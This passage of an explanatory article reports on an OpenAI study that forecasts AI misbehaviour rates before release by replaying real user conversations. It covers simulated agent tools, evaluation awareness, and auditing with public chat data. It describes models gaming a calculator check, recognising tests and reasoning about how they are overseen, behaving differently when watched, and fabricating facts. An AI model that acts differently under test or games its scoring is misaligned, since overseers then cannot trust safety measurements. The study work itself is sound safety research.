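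$$\frac{r}{s_{5.2}} = \frac{r}{s_{5.4}} \times \frac{s_{5.4}}{s_{5.2}}.$$

The first factor on the right is the error from the environment, since the model and conversations are the same and only the surrounding software differs. The second is the error from the change in conversations. If one factor is above 1 and the other is below 1, they partly cancel.

The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one on calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main fault was that they generated answers with different software from the kind that serves ChatGPT, and they have since corrected this. This is easier to fix than a wrong guess about what users will ask. But the 2.5 figure comes from a single update between similar models, and a release that attracts new kinds of users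 could change the conversations much more.

Conversations also change while a model is deployed. In the median category, the misbehaviour rate varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models, though changes to the system prompt may account for some of this. The study sampled conversations from a long period, but Williams and colleagues now think the most recent ones would have been a better choice.

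Agents are harder to simulate because what an agent does next depends on files, websites and programs that may have changed since the original conversation. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. The researchers therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services.

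They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. A model was shown a real and a simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the tool simulator had no extra help and 49.5% of the time when it had all of the extra help, where 50% would mean the model could not tell them apart. When GPT-5.4 was simulated on its own sessions, the simulated misbehaviour rates were close to the real ones. This result is more relevant to forecasting.

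### Evaluation awareness

Real conversations also have the advantage of not looking like tests. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognize that someone is testing it. Williams and colleagues measured it for GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation was a test or real use. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for *metagaming*, or any reasoning about how people oversee or score it.

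| Source of the conversations | Detector says "test" | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

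The tests for scheming check whether a model deceives people or sabotages work, and the tests for reward hacking check whether it games a task's scoring. The detector flagged 98.9% to 100% of the tests in each traditional group, mostly because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions. Most of the real conversations it flagged came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

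OpenAI concludes that models do not seem able to distinguish simulated conversations from real ones. The flag rates of 5.1% and 5.4% do not establish this, because the detector had to separate tests from real use, not simulations from real use. Two sets of conversations can be flagged at the same rate and still differ in ways that a more direct question would reveal. The side-by-side comparison is better evidence, but it covers only coding sessions.

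In the forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a reader asked what triggers the remaining awareness and whether it occurs in the situations that matter most for safety. A commenter replied that tool errors and other surprises trigger it, such as a file that has changed since the model last read it. The commenter said awareness is lower in simulation because these surprises are less common in simulations without simulated tools than in real use. The reader's concern is reasonable because Williams and colleagues say that unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behaviour, and awareness could be high in those conversations even if the average is low.

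Recognizing a test matters only if it changes what the model does. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which Anthropic weakened internal features of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were linked to fake or suspicious content. The model then less often mentioned being tested, and it misbehaved more.

Agents can also do worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found this in all six models it studied, based on how they responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved its success rate in opposite directions. The gap between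 tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the test's purpose wrongly.

A pass/fail suite measures how a model behaves on prompts it can usually recognize as tests, so its failure rate may be too low or too high for real use. Even a comparison of two models can mislead. Suppose both fail on 4% of prompts when they think the request is real and on 1% when they suspect a test. If the old model suspects a test on 20% of the suite's prompts and the new one on 80%, the measured failure rate falls from 3.4% to 1.6%, although users whose requests never seem like tests would see no improvement.

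### Public conversations for outside auditors

Labs usually can't share users' conversations with outside researchers, as OpenAI acknowledges. Williams and colleagues therefore tried their method on WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Its creators offered users free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to publish their chats. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each wrote a new final answer for 100,000 of the chats.

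Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would have the lower rate in 63.9% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. An outside auditor would usually also lack the model's private reasoning, which the judges read when they look for misaligned behaviour. Without it, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

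Some of the uncertainty comes from the sample size. If the true rate is 5 per 100,000, an auditor who samples 100,000 conversations expects five flagged answers, give or take two, so even a doubling of the rate could go unnoticed. WildChat consists of old conversations with OpenAI's models, so it may predict the behaviour of other companies' models less well.

### What old conversations leave out

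OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. The study had a sample of about that size for each of the first three models, and a behaviour at that rate would appear in it once on average. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million, but it would happen ten times a day if users had 100 million conversations daily. Importance sampling could help with such failures, but only those that the sampled conversations can trigger.

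Old conversations cannot trigger failures that depend on something new. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some staff a model trained for long-running tasks. The model failed in ways that existing pre-release tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access. Replaying conversations with earlier models would probably have missed these failures too, because a single new answer gives a persistent model little opportunity to fail.

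The check after release uses the same judges as the forecast, so it tests the simulation but not the judges. If a judge misses half of all harassment both before and after release, the forecast can match the measured rate even though both are half the true rate. Several categories also depend on the model's reasoning. For example, an answer counts as a fabricated fact only if the reasoning indicates that the model's claim is untrue. If future models reason less openly, the measured rate of fabrication could fall while users receive as many false claims as before.

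### Combining simulation with fixed tests and auditing

In *How we measure alignment*, published on 3 December 2026, OpenAI describes three approaches. The second includes deployment simulation, along with monitoring of training and of the models its own staff use.

Each method samples different prompts. Fixed tests can include severe harms that rarely come up in a random sample of conversations. Simulation estimates how often ordinary users will run into a problem, and auditors look for requests that neither users nor test writers have tried. The results can therefore differ, and GPT-5.4's two failure rates on hate can both be correct. The rate on difficult prompts is more relevant when someone is trying to get hateful text, while the rate in ordinary use is more relevant to how much of it everyone else will see.

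Findings from one method can also improve another. OpenAI built new tests from the long-running model's failures before it restored limited access. After someone noticed calculator hacking, it became a category with its own judge.

One advantage of a forecast over a test score is that the outcome can prove the forecast wrong. According to the forum post, "safety evals should be forecasts with post-release scorecards, not just obstacle courses". For now, only the developer can check a forecast against the outcome, because only the developer has the conversations.

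Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) describes a first step towards outside checks. Staff from Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December 2026, unpaid, reviewing its internal alignment tests. OpenAI may ask for redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about unreleased OpenAI models. The agreed access includes selected tests, transcripts from training and evaluation runs, and the models' raw reasoning. The announcement does not mention users' conversations, which Transluce would need to check a deployment forecast independently.
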